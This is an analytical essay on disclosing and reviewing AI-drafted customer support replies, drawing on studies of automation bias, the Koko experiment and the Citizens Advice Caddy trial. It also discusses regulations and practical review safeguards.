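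Much depends on whether the business has to prove that the review was real. In 2023, a Dutch appeal court considered Uber's use of software to detect suspected fraud by drivers. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases before it deactivated the drivers' accounts. The court wasn't satisfied that this human involvement was much more than symbolic, so having a reviewer did not exempt the decisions from Article 22.

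AB 3030 could work in a similar way if regulators required clinics to show that a provider had opened the patient's message and spent a plausible amount of time on the draft. That wouldn't prove that the provider had thought about the draft, but it would rule out approving 1,000 messages in an afternoon after three seconds of review each. New York's proposal already contains a presumption against businesses that offer no way to reach a person, and the city could add another for claims of human review.

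### What businesses object to

InternetWorks, an industry group, told California's legislators that a single set of rules doesn't suit every service, from free apps to online marketplaces. The signed version of AB 1609 addresses much of this objection. It exempts free services, including those with an optional paid upgrade, and lines intended only for other businesses. It also doesn't require companies without a phone line by January 2027 to add one, and it lets companies meet the good-faith duties with "commercially reasonable" standards. But a marketplace with $600 million in revenue will still face the same timetable as an airline many times its size.

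The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objects to unclear definitions. Tomkowitz (2026) argues in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, testimony on AI bills before New York's City Council, that broad definitions of terms such as "chatbot" could include ordinary customer service tools and productivity software. Those bills are separate from the department's rule, but agent assist could raise the same issue. Tomkowitz wants lawmakers to concentrate on high-risk uses. But a wrong refund period, though a low risk for each customer, can still cost thousands of them money.

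The Chamber also complains that businesses have to comply before they know the standard. Colorado's rules on automated decisions and conversational AI are due to take effect on 1 January 2027 but were still in draft in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least 12 months after publication of the final rules, or a phased start, and lists meaningful human review among the highest-impact obligations. Colorado's attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replies that this promise isn't binding.

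That objection has some merit. A firm can add an AI notice to a chatbot in a day, but real review may require more staff, lower targets and new logs. However, a long delay would leave customers with no right to a meaningful review in the meantime. Requiring disclosure first and review later seems a reasonable compromise.

Consumer advocates and businesses should at least be able to agree on one change to New York's proposal while it is still a draft. The city could state whether a reply that an AI writes and a human agent sends counts as communication by technology. If it does, agents and firms will know that they can't avoid the rule by having a person click "send". Otherwise, the city will have to decide whether businesses should be allowed to avoid the rule by hiring people to send AI-written replies.

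## What should customers be told, and how do they react?

A firm can comply with the law and still leave customers with a false idea of who wrote to them. The retailer whose human agent sends 36 of 40 replies as unedited AI drafts probably doesn't have to mention the AI under California's customer service law or the EU's AI Act. Whether it should mention the AI anyway is an ethical question that depends partly on what customers would do with the information. The best-known dispute about this kind of disclosure comes from mental health support.

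### The Koko experiment

Koko is a nonprofit service where people post about their problems and anonymous volunteers write back. More than 2 million people have used it, most of them adolescents, according to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023). In its introduction on the chat platform Discord, Koko promised to connect users with real people.

In October 2022, Koko began offering volunteers replies drafted by GPT-3, which they could edit, send or reject. Cofounder Rob Morris announced the results on 6 January 2023 in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, where he put the number of messages at about 30,000. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those that volunteers wrote alone, and response times halved to well under a minute. But Morris wrote that "once people learned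 the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work."

Many readers took this to mean that Koko had hidden the AI from people in distress and told them afterwards. Morris then said that the "people" he meant were himself and his team. He told Gizmodo, in *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that Koko had explained the AI when users signed up. He also said he had ended the test after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile". In Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), he added that recipients saw a note every time a volunteer used the AI.

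If so, people still rated the messages highly after seeing the note, which is nearly the opposite of what the thread seemed to show. But *Discord's Kokobot Triggers an Ethics Controversy* reports that users' ratings fell once they learned of the AI. Morris had no official data to share, according to the NBC News report *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). Volunteers also chose when to use an AI draft, so they may have done so for posts that were easier to answer.

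The note read only "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Discord users also posted their problems through a Koko bot, so some may have thought the bot had only delivered the message.

Leslie Wolf, a law professor who studies research ethics, was worried about how little Koko told recipients, who could avoid the experiment only by not reading the reply. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone testing technology on vulnerable people should "overly disclose" what they are doing. Koko had not asked an ethics board to review the test, and the ethicist Alex John London said it should have, even if the law didn't require it. Morris replied that Koko monitored the responses and always directed users at higher risk to crisis lines. He later said Koko was looking into outside ethics review.

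Most support conversations are less sensitive than this, but in those too, a firm can truthfully mention its AI with wording that leaves customers unsure what the AI did.

### Patients liked the drafts but not the label

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) examines patients' reactions to AI-written text separately from their reactions to being told about it. The survey covered 1,455 members of an advisory committee at Duke University's health system. Each received up to three invented patient messages with replies. The messages were a refill request, a question about a side effect, and a message about a scan that might show cancer.

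Either GPT-3.5 or doctors wrote each reply. The researchers randomly assigned it a statement that a doctor wrote it, a statement that an AI wrote it, or no statement, so AI replies were sometimes attributed to doctors and vice versa.

On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for making them feel cared for. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the doctor label and by 0.09 compared with no label. These differences are small, and 78% of ratings were still positive with the AI label, against 82% with the doctor label and 81% with no label.

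The researchers found no sign that the label mattered more for one type of text than the other, so the effects of label and text type can be added together. An AI draft labeled as AI would score about 0.2 points higher than a doctor's own reply with no label. A clinic that hides its use of AI for fear of upsetting patients therefore gains very little.

Satisfaction was about the same with the doctor label as with no label. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a person wrote the message unless told otherwise. If so, patients who are told nothing will sometimes wrongly believe that a person wrote it.

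The respondents were volunteers from one health system and were older and better educated than the committee as a whole. In late 2023, they judged messages about imaginary patients. Doctors had checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so the survey only shows how people react to accurate drafts. Patients might be just as pleased with inaccurate ones.

In a follow-up, 893 of the respondents ranked five ways of disclosing AI help. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools," which Duke is adopting. But this wording may be popular because it discloses so little. A patient could easily take "automated tools" to mean a spellchecker, and the statement is false if Dr. T. sends an AI draft unedited.

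### Trust in the person who used AI

Labels seem to affect what people think of the sender more than what they think of the text. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned of AI use in grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

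Trust still fell when the disclosure was softened to say that a human had reviewed the AI's output, which is probably what a firm using agent assist would want to say. It fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann tested an explanation for why disclosing AI use lowers trust. People saw someone who disclosed it as departing from normal practice, then as less committed to the work and less authentic, and so trusted them less. This is a problem for human agents, who usually don't choose the software. If customers' ratings affect agents' pay, a label disclosing AI use could cost an agent money for a decision the firm made, and a firm that adds one should adjust for that.

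People are also suspicious when they know that AI wrote some messages but not others. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) summarizes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people judged Airbnb hosts by their profiles. They trusted hosts about equally whether all the profiles were labeled as AI-written or all were labeled as human-written. When they saw a mix, they trusted the hosts with AI-written profiles significantly less.

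When a support conversation mixes AI drafts with an agent's own writing and the messages aren't labeled, customers will often suspect the wrong ones. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reviews studies in which most people couldn't reliably distinguish AI text from human text and relied on misleading clues, such as wordiness and grammatical errors. An agent writing in a second language might therefore be suspected of using AI because of a mistake that the AI would be unlikely to make.

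### Experiments with customers

The largest effect comes from sales. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites a finding by Luo and colleagues that telling customers they were dealing with an AI cut purchases by more than 79%. That research dates from 2019, and a customer who needs a refund has more reason to stay in the conversation than someone who receives an unwanted sales call.

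More recent experiments found smaller effects. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested a voice chatbot on 11,000 truck drivers who used a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot cut the response rate by about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words made drivers more likely to respond and reduced the harm from disclosure. A firm could therefore disclose its chatbot but design its speech so that customers think less about the disclosure.

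*Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?* (Villanova, 2026) reports experiments on companies' replies to health care reviews. Consumers generally couldn't tell which replies came from ChatGPT-3.5, but they were less satisfied when told that AI had written one. The reaction was milder when the company disclosed this itself than when the review site added a tag. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI seemed to take the site's tag as a sign that the company had been hiding something.

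Firms that put people behind a chatbot face the question of whether to tell customers that a person is involved. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2019 experiment with 8,966 customers of a telecommunications company. The company's chatbot introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". When it had low confidence in an answer, an employee could approve its suggestion, edit it or write a new reply. Employees stepped in during 61% of the chats.

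Some customers saw a notice at the start that a human colleague might answer, and others saw one when an employee stepped in. Both notices led customers to write as they would to a person, in longer and more natural sentences. A second experiment found that they did so because they wanted to make a good impression. The chatbot understood these messages less well, so employees had more work. Today's chatbots handle full sentences far better, so the extra work has probably shrunk, but customers evidently behave differently when they know a person may be reading.

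These results show how much satisfaction and trust a firm may lose through disclosure, but they don't fully measure whether disclosure helps customers. Some loss of trust may be deserved. If a label leads a customer to check a refund period that turns out to be wrong, it has helped her even if she gives the firm a lower rating. To measure this, researchers would have to give customers either correct or wrong replies, with and without labels, and see what they did next.

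*The Disclosure Dilemma*, an experiment with 1,500 people, comes a little closer. Readers who were told at the outset that AI had produced a public health message retained 17% less information but kept their confidence in the institution behind it. Those who found out afterwards trusted the source substantially less. In the headphones example, a customer who pays less attention to a labelled reply might forget a correct 30-day deadline.

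### Why tell customers?

One reason to tell customers about AI use is consent, since they may object to sending their order history or an account of an illness through a vendor's system. But a notice gives them a real choice only if they can get help another way. If their only alternative is to give up on a refund, the company has informed them without asking for their agreement.

Customers also need to know how far to rely on a reply. When a named person writes "You have 60 days", customers can reasonably assume that the person knows the policy or has looked it up. If the agent only clicked to send an AI draft, the name leads customers to trust the reply more than they should. This matters most when a customer is about to act on the answer, for example by waiting until day 40 to return the headphones.

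A label is a poor substitute for checking, though. Suppose 1,000 customers receive labelled drafts about refunds, and 20 of the drafts are wrong. If one customer in ten spends five minutes looking up the policy, they spend 500 minutes in total and find about two errors. If agents instead checked every draft for 30 seconds and caught 70% of the errors, they would find 14 in the same total time. A firm that adds "AI can make mistakes" and cuts its own checking has shifted the work to customers, who do it less efficiently.

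The last reason is that expressions of sympathy describe what somebody felt. If an agent sends an AI draft that says "I was so sorry to read about your mother" without reading it, nobody felt sorry, whereas "You have 30 days" is equally true whoever writes it. Sympathy is also an important part of the AI's appeal. At the subscription company that Zhang and Narayandas studied, customers' moods improved more with the empathy in agents' messages than with the solutions.

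People seem to value the human effort behind kind words. Morris compared AI sympathy to an electronic greeting card, which can feel less meaningful than a paper one with the same text. This fits Khadpe and colleagues' finding that an AI label makes a message weaker evidence of its sender's character.

But in a controlled study of peer support, nearly half of the recipients preferred messages that supporters had written with AI help, and they rated them 20% more empathetic, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed*. An AI can help people express concern they feel, so an agent who reads about a customer's bereavement and means the condolences hasn't deceived anyone by using the AI's phrasing.

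Most apologies in customer support are conventional, and few customers think an agent is personally upset about a late parcel. A sensible rule would be to let AI draft routine apologies but have agents write their own messages about death, illness or serious hardship, or at least read the AI's words and mean them.

### Why not tell them?

One argument against telling customers about AI drafts is that a draft is just another writing tool, and the agent is the author of whatever they choose to send. Businesses don't disclose their use of templates or spellcheckers either. This argument is convincing when the agent has read and checked the draft. It is much weaker when the agent hasn't read it, because nobody has checked the draft, whereas a colleague may have checked a template in advance.

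People may also ignore the notices. Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that a bare disclosure will mean little to patients, while a full explanation of the technology may overwhelm them. If every firm put a notice on every support reply, customers would soon be as used to them as they are to cookie banners.

The remaining objection is that a firm that honestly labels its AI drafts may get lower ratings than a competitor that uses the same software and says nothing. The risk of exposure won't always make silence the worse choice. Suppose a label lowers each customer's rating by 0.1 points, and a customer who later finds out about unlabeled drafts rates the firm a full point lower. Silence then gives higher average ratings as long as fewer than one customer in ten finds out. Since customers rarely recognize AI text, a firm could reasonably expect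 that few will.

This is an argument for common rules rather than for secrecy. If every firm disclosed its use of AI drafts, none would lose customers to competitors that hid theirs. The Airbnb experiment also suggests that the loss of trust might largely disappear once AI labels are everywhere, though that is a lot to conclude from one experiment on hosts' profiles. Until there are common rules, a firm's commercial interest in silence still doesn't give it a right to mislead people.

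### Three ways to disclose

A firm can put one notice at the start of a conversation, label each message, or answer customers who ask. Each option has a different weakness in a conversation with several authors.

| Form | What the customer learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice per conversation | That AI may write some replies | Doesn't identify which ones, and is easy to forget |
| Label per message | Which replies began as drafts | Doesn't show how much the agent checked or changed |
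| Answer on request | Whatever the customer wants to know | Helps only customers who think to ask |

Labels on individual messages are hard to apply when agents edit AI drafts, though they look like the most precise option. If an agent rewrites nine sentences out of ten, an AI label is misleading. If changing one word removes the label, agents whose ratings suffer from it will learn to make trivial edits. Labels also show customers a mix of human and AI messages, and people are most suspicious of AI messages when they see both kinds together.

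One notice at the start is simpler, but it can leave people unsure about what happened later. Gnewuch and colleagues showed 120 people videos of a customer's chat with the telecommunications chatbot and asked how strongly they believed a human had been involved, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 1.46 without a notice, 3.76 with a notice at the start and 6.17 with a notice when the employee stepped in. The opening notice said only that a person might answer, which explains some of the uncertainty. Even so, customers are more likely to understand a change if the firm tells them when it happens.

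Telling customers about AI drafts only when they ask takes little effort and avoids bothering those who don't care. The answer has to be true, so the human agent should write it personally. Otherwise, a customer who asks "Am I talking to a person?" could receive an AI draft saying yes.

For ordinary support, the best choice is probably to combine an opening sentence such as "Our agents use AI to draft many of their replies", a notice at every handoff, and a truthful answer to anyone who asks. The firm should add "and check each one" only if its agents do. It should also tell customers when people can read their chatbot conversations, since customers may want to phrase things differently or leave something out.

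### What the firm owes with or without a label

Disclosure doesn't excuse a wrong answer. A customer who knows that AI drafted the 60-day promise still needs to know how long she has. The firm should give a true answer or, if it doesn't know, say so and find out. Villanova's research found that ChatGPT sometimes wrote as if a company were taking action when it might not have been. A drafted line such as "I've passed this to our returns team" is false unless the agent does so.

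Customers also need a person who can put things right. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner in February and March 2026. Half said that generative AI made their interactions easier, but 87% called it essential that companies using it offer a way to reach a human agent. The article doesn't give the exact question, and respondents didn't have to give anything up to call access essential. They might answer differently if it meant higher prices or a long wait. The survey also concerns access to people rather than whether customers want to know about AI drafts.

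In the headphones case, the agent the customer reaches needs to be able to see the original promise and approve a refund despite the 30-day rule. A firm could let every agent honour mistaken written promises worth up to, say, $200 and send larger cases to a manager who must reply by the next day. The agent could then settle the complaint without proving who or what caused the error.

Finally, the firm should correct the answer for everyone who received it. A human agent who misremembers a rule may mislead a few customers before a colleague notices, but an outdated article can put the same error into every agent's drafts. Villanova similarly argues that even a low rate of privacy failures can produce many violations across a very large number of replies.

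Suppose 1,000 customers have read "60 days" by the time the first complaint exposes the old article. If only 1% of them ever complain, a firm that waits for complaints will help ten people. But 300 of the others may still be within the real 30-day period, and they can return their purchases in time if the firm writes to them today. If it waits two weeks, many of them will miss the deadline because of the firm's mistake.

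The fairest remedy for customers who are already too late is usually to honour the 60 days. If there were 690 of them and 10% returned a $120 product, the firm would pay $8,280 in refunds, less whatever it gets for the returned goods. Refunding only those who complain would be cheaper, but it would reward persistence and leave out people who believed what the firm told them but didn't complain.

A search for "60 days" can miss some of these customers, because drafts may say "two months" or give a date. If the firm has recorded which article each draft used, it can find every reply based on the outdated one. Otherwise, someone has to search all the refund conversations since the policy changed. The search should include replies written without a draft, since agents may have learned the wrong period from earlier drafts.

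The firm should write to customers about a mistake when someone could still lose money, miss a deadline or get hurt because of what it told them. A misspelled name doesn't justify a message, and customers who got many trivial corrections would learn to ignore the important ones. The message can be short: "On 4 May we told you that you had 60 days to return your order. Our policy was 30 days, but we will accept your return until 3 July."

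## Which ways of organising review keep it real?

A reviewer needs a reason to look for mistakes, as well as the time and information to find them. Most measures provide only one of these, so a firm will usually need several. Nobody appears to have tested any of these measures by counting how many wrong drafts support agents catch. The evidence comes mainly from laboratory experiments and from British advice offices where supervisors approved AI answers before advisers used them.

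### Accuracy instead of speed

Telling people that an automated aid can be wrong isn't enough to make them check it. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simplified flying tasks, half of them with a computer aid that told them when to act. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. Six times, the aid told them to do something that the instruments contradicted. On average they obeyed 3.92 times, and only one student never obeyed. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

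Holding people accountable for mistakes seems to work better than warning them. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reviews a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or their overall performance, rather than their speed, reduced errors of this kind. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for identifying targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

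Professionals may respond less to being held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Wilkins adds that the few experiments on accountability and automation were short, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

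For a support firm, the equivalent would be to tell agents in advance that someone will compare a random sample of their replies with the policy, and to drop or loosen the target for chats per hour. At three minutes a reply, auditing 20 replies a month takes an hour per agent. The audit can give agents a reason to check the AI's drafts, but the sample is too small to rank agents by accuracy. If 2% of an agent's replies are wrong, a sample of 20 will contain no errors in about two months out of three.

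### Answering before the draft appears

Another approach is to make people think about the question before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion.

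When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion straight away picked the right ingredient to replace only 8% of the time. People who faced one of the three obstacles did so 27% of the time, and people with no AI 49%. The obstacles helped, but people still did much worse than with no AI. There was no significant difference between the three obstacles, so answering first may work no better than a delay. People also tended to like the more effective designs least.

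Overall, the obstacles made almost no difference, with 57% correct against 56%. These averages imply that people who faced an obstacle did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% against 72%. That gap may be due to chance, but if it is real, it matters for support work. If 2% of drafts are wrong, there are 49 correct drafts for every wrong one, so even a small loss on the correct drafts could outweigh a large gain on the wrong ones.

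Writing a full reply first would also use up the time that the draft was meant to save. A firm could instead have agents enter only the key fact, such as the refund period, before the software shows them a draft about a return. An agent who enters 30 days will probably notice that the draft promises 60, and one who doesn't know the period has to look it up. The method fails when an experienced agent remembers the old 60-day rule and enters 60.

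### The current rule beside each claim

Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that explanations help only when checking them is easier than doing the task, and when reviewers have a reason to look. A short policy passage beside each claim can meet the first condition, because reading a sentence takes a few seconds while looking up the policy may take 30, but it doesn't give reviewers a reason to look. People who tested the British government's chatbot liked being able to check its answers at the source, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), but this doesn't show that they used the links to find errors.

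In the headphones case, a passage from the outdated article would agree with the draft. A safer check would take the rule from the system that the returns department uses to accept or refuse parcels and apply it to the customer's order. The screen could then show "Return period ended 10 days ago" beside the draft's promise of 60 days, and even a new agent would see the conflict.

Most of the cost comes from connecting the systems and keeping the rules in one place. A firm that has done this can also give the AI the same information, which would prevent many of the errors.

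### No single click for promises

One-click sending is convenient for greetings and parcel updates. For refunds, deadlines and other commitments, the firm can add a step that requires the agent to know the correct fact. For example, the draft could read "You have __ days to return your order" and leave the agent to fill in the number.

A box labelled "I have checked this reply" is a poor substitute, because agents will soon tick it as automatically as they click "send".

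The closest evidence is again the meal experiment, in which a delay or an extra click reduced over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite research in which added friction changed how much people relied on AI. Neither the experiment nor the cited research tested a blank that the reviewer has to fill.

Filling in the blanks takes little time if the firm is selective. Suppose one draft in ten contains a commitment and filling in the blank takes 15 seconds. That adds 25 minutes per 1,000 drafts, compared with more than eight hours for a 30-second check of every draft. However, the software has to recognize commitments, and it might miss a vague one such as "Don't worry, we'll cover that."

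### Fewer chats at once

Having fewer chats open gives agents time to check, and research on complacency suggests that they would also pay more attention to each draft. Limiting open chats is probably the most expensive measure. An agent with three eight-minute chats open finishes about 22 an hour, but with two, only 15, so the firm would need about 50% more agents if chats stayed the same length. Chats would probably get somewhat shorter, because customers would wait less for each reply.

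Agents won't necessarily spend the extra time checking drafts, because those with a target for chats per hour have a strong incentive to use it to finish sooner. A more limited version would be to stop assigning an agent new chats while a draft about a refund or another commitment is waiting for review.

### A second AI as checker

A second AI can compare every draft with the policy within seconds, and the firm can require it to check each claim. But it may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the draft.

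Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, ten because the model invented something and ten because it relied on an outdated article. A checker that reads the same articles might catch nine of the inventions and none of the errors from the outdated article. Its vendor could truthfully advertise a 90% catch rate on invented claims, although the checker caught only 45% of all the errors. Using a different company's model might help with the inventions, but catching the outdated information would require a different source.

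The checker can also make agents less careful. Without it, agents who catch 70% of errors would let six of the 20 through. If they stay as careful with it, about three get through. But if a green tick on each approved draft lowers their catch rate to 30%, about eight get through, more than without the checker. One remedy is to show agents only warnings and never approvals, although a missing warning could reassure them too.

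False alarms have a similar effect. The automated checkers tested on Stanford's patient messages flagged about a fifth of the drafts. If most warnings are trivial, agents will learn to dismiss them.

### Caddy: a supervisor approves each answer

The AI assistant Caddy is the best-known case of an organisation having one person check an AI's answer and another pass it on. The Greater Manchester branch of Citizens Advice built Caddy and later developed it further with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a British government unit. Citizens Advice is a network of charities in England and Wales that helps people with problems such as debt, benefits and housing.

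Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the steps. An adviser, the human agent in this service, types a client's question into the office chat software. Caddy searches GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance, then writes an answer with links. A supervisor reads it, can edit it or add context, and approves or rejects it with a thumbs up or down. The adviser gets the answer only after this review, then explains it to the client, usually in different words.

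This has two advantages over an agent reviewing their own drafts. The supervisor knows more than a trainee and isn't talking to the client at the same time. The adviser also has to understand the answer well enough to explain it, which gives them a second chance to notice anything that doesn't fit the client's case.

#### What the trial found

i.AI ran a randomised controlled trial, and six local offices took part in the pilot. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports results from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy. About 80% of its answers were good enough to go to advisers without revision, usually within four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as the control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. The government's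 summary, *Caddy*, states the last result as if advisers really had resolved more problems, but it rests on what they reported.

Sources differ on the time saved. Stanford Justice Innovation cites a drop in response time from ten minutes to four, while Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), a repost of a Sky News story, cites a drop in average call length from eight minutes to four. These may be different measurements, since a call includes more than waiting for an answer.

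Stanford Justice Innovation also treats the 80% approval rate as an accuracy rate. That would be right only if the supervisors caught every mistake and never revised a correct answer. The table shows three situations that would produce the same approval rate if supervisors revised only wrong answers.

| Wrong answers per 100 | Supervisors' catch rate | Approved unrevised | Wrong answers among those approved |
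|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 80 | 0 |
| 25 | 80% | 80 | 5 |
| 40 | 50% | 80 | 20 |

The published results don't show which row is closest to the truth. To find out, an expert would have to check a sample of the approved answers without knowing what the supervisor had decided. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) lists the unit's six standard measures, which include time saved, user satisfaction and the accuracy of a tool's output compared with a person's, but not the reviewer's catch rate. The published results also don't include any follow-up with clients to see whether the advice worked.

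#### Can every answer keep its supervisor?

Citizens Advice built Caddy partly because it had too few experienced supervisors, but those supervisors then had to approve Caddy's answers. Some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called the supervisor "a crucial safeguard", but also said the charity planned to automate answers that were consistently correct.

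By September 2026, more than 40 offices were using Caddy. *Building better frontline services*, a government page, says Caddy now sends answers for human checks "when needed", which suggests that supervisors no longer see all of them. It also reports a 90% approval rating, but that is advisers' opinion of the tool, so it doesn't show an improvement on the supervisors' 80%.

Selective checking isn't necessarily a step backwards. One plan was to build a bank of answers that, like the old library replies, would be checked in advance so that advisers could use them without further review. Each answer would need an owner and an expiry date, because benefit rates and legal rules change. Otherwise the bank could go out of date as the returns article did, but on a larger scale.

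### Are reviewers checking, or just clicking?

Organisations often judge drafts by how little people change them. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, tested AI-written letters that confirm the advice a client has received. The charity's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that of more than 500 letters, over 45% were ready to send unchanged and another 47% needed only a few minutes' editing. These figures are useful evidence of time saved, but their value as evidence of accuracy depends on how carefully the advisers read the letters.

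Two support teams can send the same share of drafts unedited but catch very different numbers of errors. Suppose each team gets 1,000 drafts, 20 of them wrong, and sends 900 unedited. The first team's 100 edits include corrections to 14 of the wrong drafts. The second team's edits change only the greeting or the tone. The first team's customers get six wrong replies and the second team's get 20, but both teams' dashboards show 90% of drafts sent unedited.

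A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. If it rises from 70% to 90% after an upgrade, the drafts may have improved or the agents may have stopped reading them.

#### Planting errors on purpose

A firm can tell the two teams apart with seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong drafts that it inserts to test reviewers and stops before they reach customers. The Biro exercise tested physicians in much the same way.

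Airports have long tested their security officers in a similar way. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the officer responds, and then tells the officer it was a test. The tests also keep officers in practice at spotting weapons, which they would otherwise almost never see.

Suppose a firm seeds 60 errors over a month, and its agents catch 36. The estimated catch rate is 36 ÷ 60, or 60%. Its standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 60, which is about 6.3 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 72%. The firm can conclude that its agents do check, but probably miss at least a quarter of the errors. To halve the margin, it would need four times as many seeded errors.

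The calculation treats each test as independent. If the same few agents saw most of the errors, or if all 60 were about refunds, the true uncertainty would be greater.

Results for individual agents are far less certain. If 20 agents each see three of the 60 errors, an agent who normally catches 60% of errors will still miss all three about 6% of the time. Even if all 20 agents are equally good, on average about one will score zero, and a firm that disciplined that agent would be punishing them for a chance result.

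Seeded errors are better taken from wrong drafts that the AI really produced, including some that rely on outdated articles and some that omit an exception. Planting only misspelled product names would make review look more effective than it is, because those are easy to spot. The firm should keep seeded errors rare, because agents who meet one every hour will be more alert than usual. Sixty errors among 40,000 drafts is 0.15%, which would hardly change what agents expect.

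A firm should combine these seeded-error tests with an audit of the replies that customers actually received. If the audit finds eight wrong replies per 1,000 drafts and agents catch 60% of errors, the AI is getting about 20 drafts per 1,000 wrong. Without the tests, the firm couldn't tell whether a low error rate in the audit was due to good drafts or to agents catching the mistakes.

#### When the test draft is in a live chat

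An error planted in a draft could become a real promise to a customer, a risk that fictional weapons on X-ray images don't pose to passengers. The firm's server should hold every outgoing message in a test conversation until it has confirmed that the planted error is gone. Disabling the send button on the test draft isn't enough, because the agent might copy the text into another window or keep the wrong sentence while editing the rest. Firms should test dangerous advice only on copies of closed conversations, even though agents may behave differently when they know no customer is waiting.

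Agents may also resent being tricked by their employer, especially if they are already short of time. The firm can reduce this resentment by announcing the programme, though not the timing of the tests, and by explaining each test as soon as the agent has acted. It should report results by team and agree in advance that a missed test won't affect anyone's pay. If agents miss most refund errors, the firm should fix the refund screen or reduce the workload.

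### A record for every message

When a real error gets through, the firm has to find out how. A useful record would contain seven items for each message:

- the original draft
- the version of the AI model that wrote it
- the sources on the screen, including which edition of each article
- every edit, or a note that there was none
- how long the draft was on the screen
- who or what sent the message
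- how many chats and waiting customers the agent had at the time

Suppose the record of the headphones reply shows that the AI wrote "60 days" at 14:02:10, citing a returns article that nobody had edited for 18 months. The agent, who had five chats open, sent the draft unchanged six seconds later. This is mostly the firm's failure. The model repeated the article's figure, but the firm left the old article up, showed the agent nothing that contradicted it, and set a workload that left no time to search.

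Change a few entries and the conclusion changes too.

| What the record shows | Where it shifts the blame |
|---|---|
| The only source was the current 30-day article, but the draft promised 60 days | Towards the vendor, for a model that contradicted its source |
| The current article was on the screen for 50 seconds, and the agent had no other chats | Towards the agent |
| The draft promised 30 days, and the agent changed it to 60 | Away from the vendor, and towards the agent or whoever taught them the old rule |
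| Refund errors began on the day the vendor changed the model | Towards the vendor, and towards the firm if it knew of the change and ran no tests |
| An automatic rule sent the reply under the agent's name | Away from the agent, and towards whoever turned the rule on |

A firm that keeps only the final message can't tell these cases apart, and it would probably blame the agent in all of them. The firm should keep its own copy of the record instead of relying on the vendor's, in case the firm and the vendor disagree over who pays.

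The time a draft spends on screen is the weakest evidence that an agent reviewed it. An agent who knows the policy well can check a refund period in two seconds, and a draft can stay open for a minute while the agent answers someone else. If the firm sets a minimum time, agents will learn to wait before clicking. Time on screen is most useful for spotting extreme cases.

### Protecting the people in the record

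A log that can be used to clear an agent of blame can also be used to monitor everything the agent does. In March 2025, Pearson described a dashboard for Caddy that tracks what advisers ask in order to build "a comprehensive picture of each adviser's knowledge strengths" and their possible gaps. The stated purpose is training, but advisers who think every question counts as a weakness may ask fewer questions and guess more often when they answer clients.

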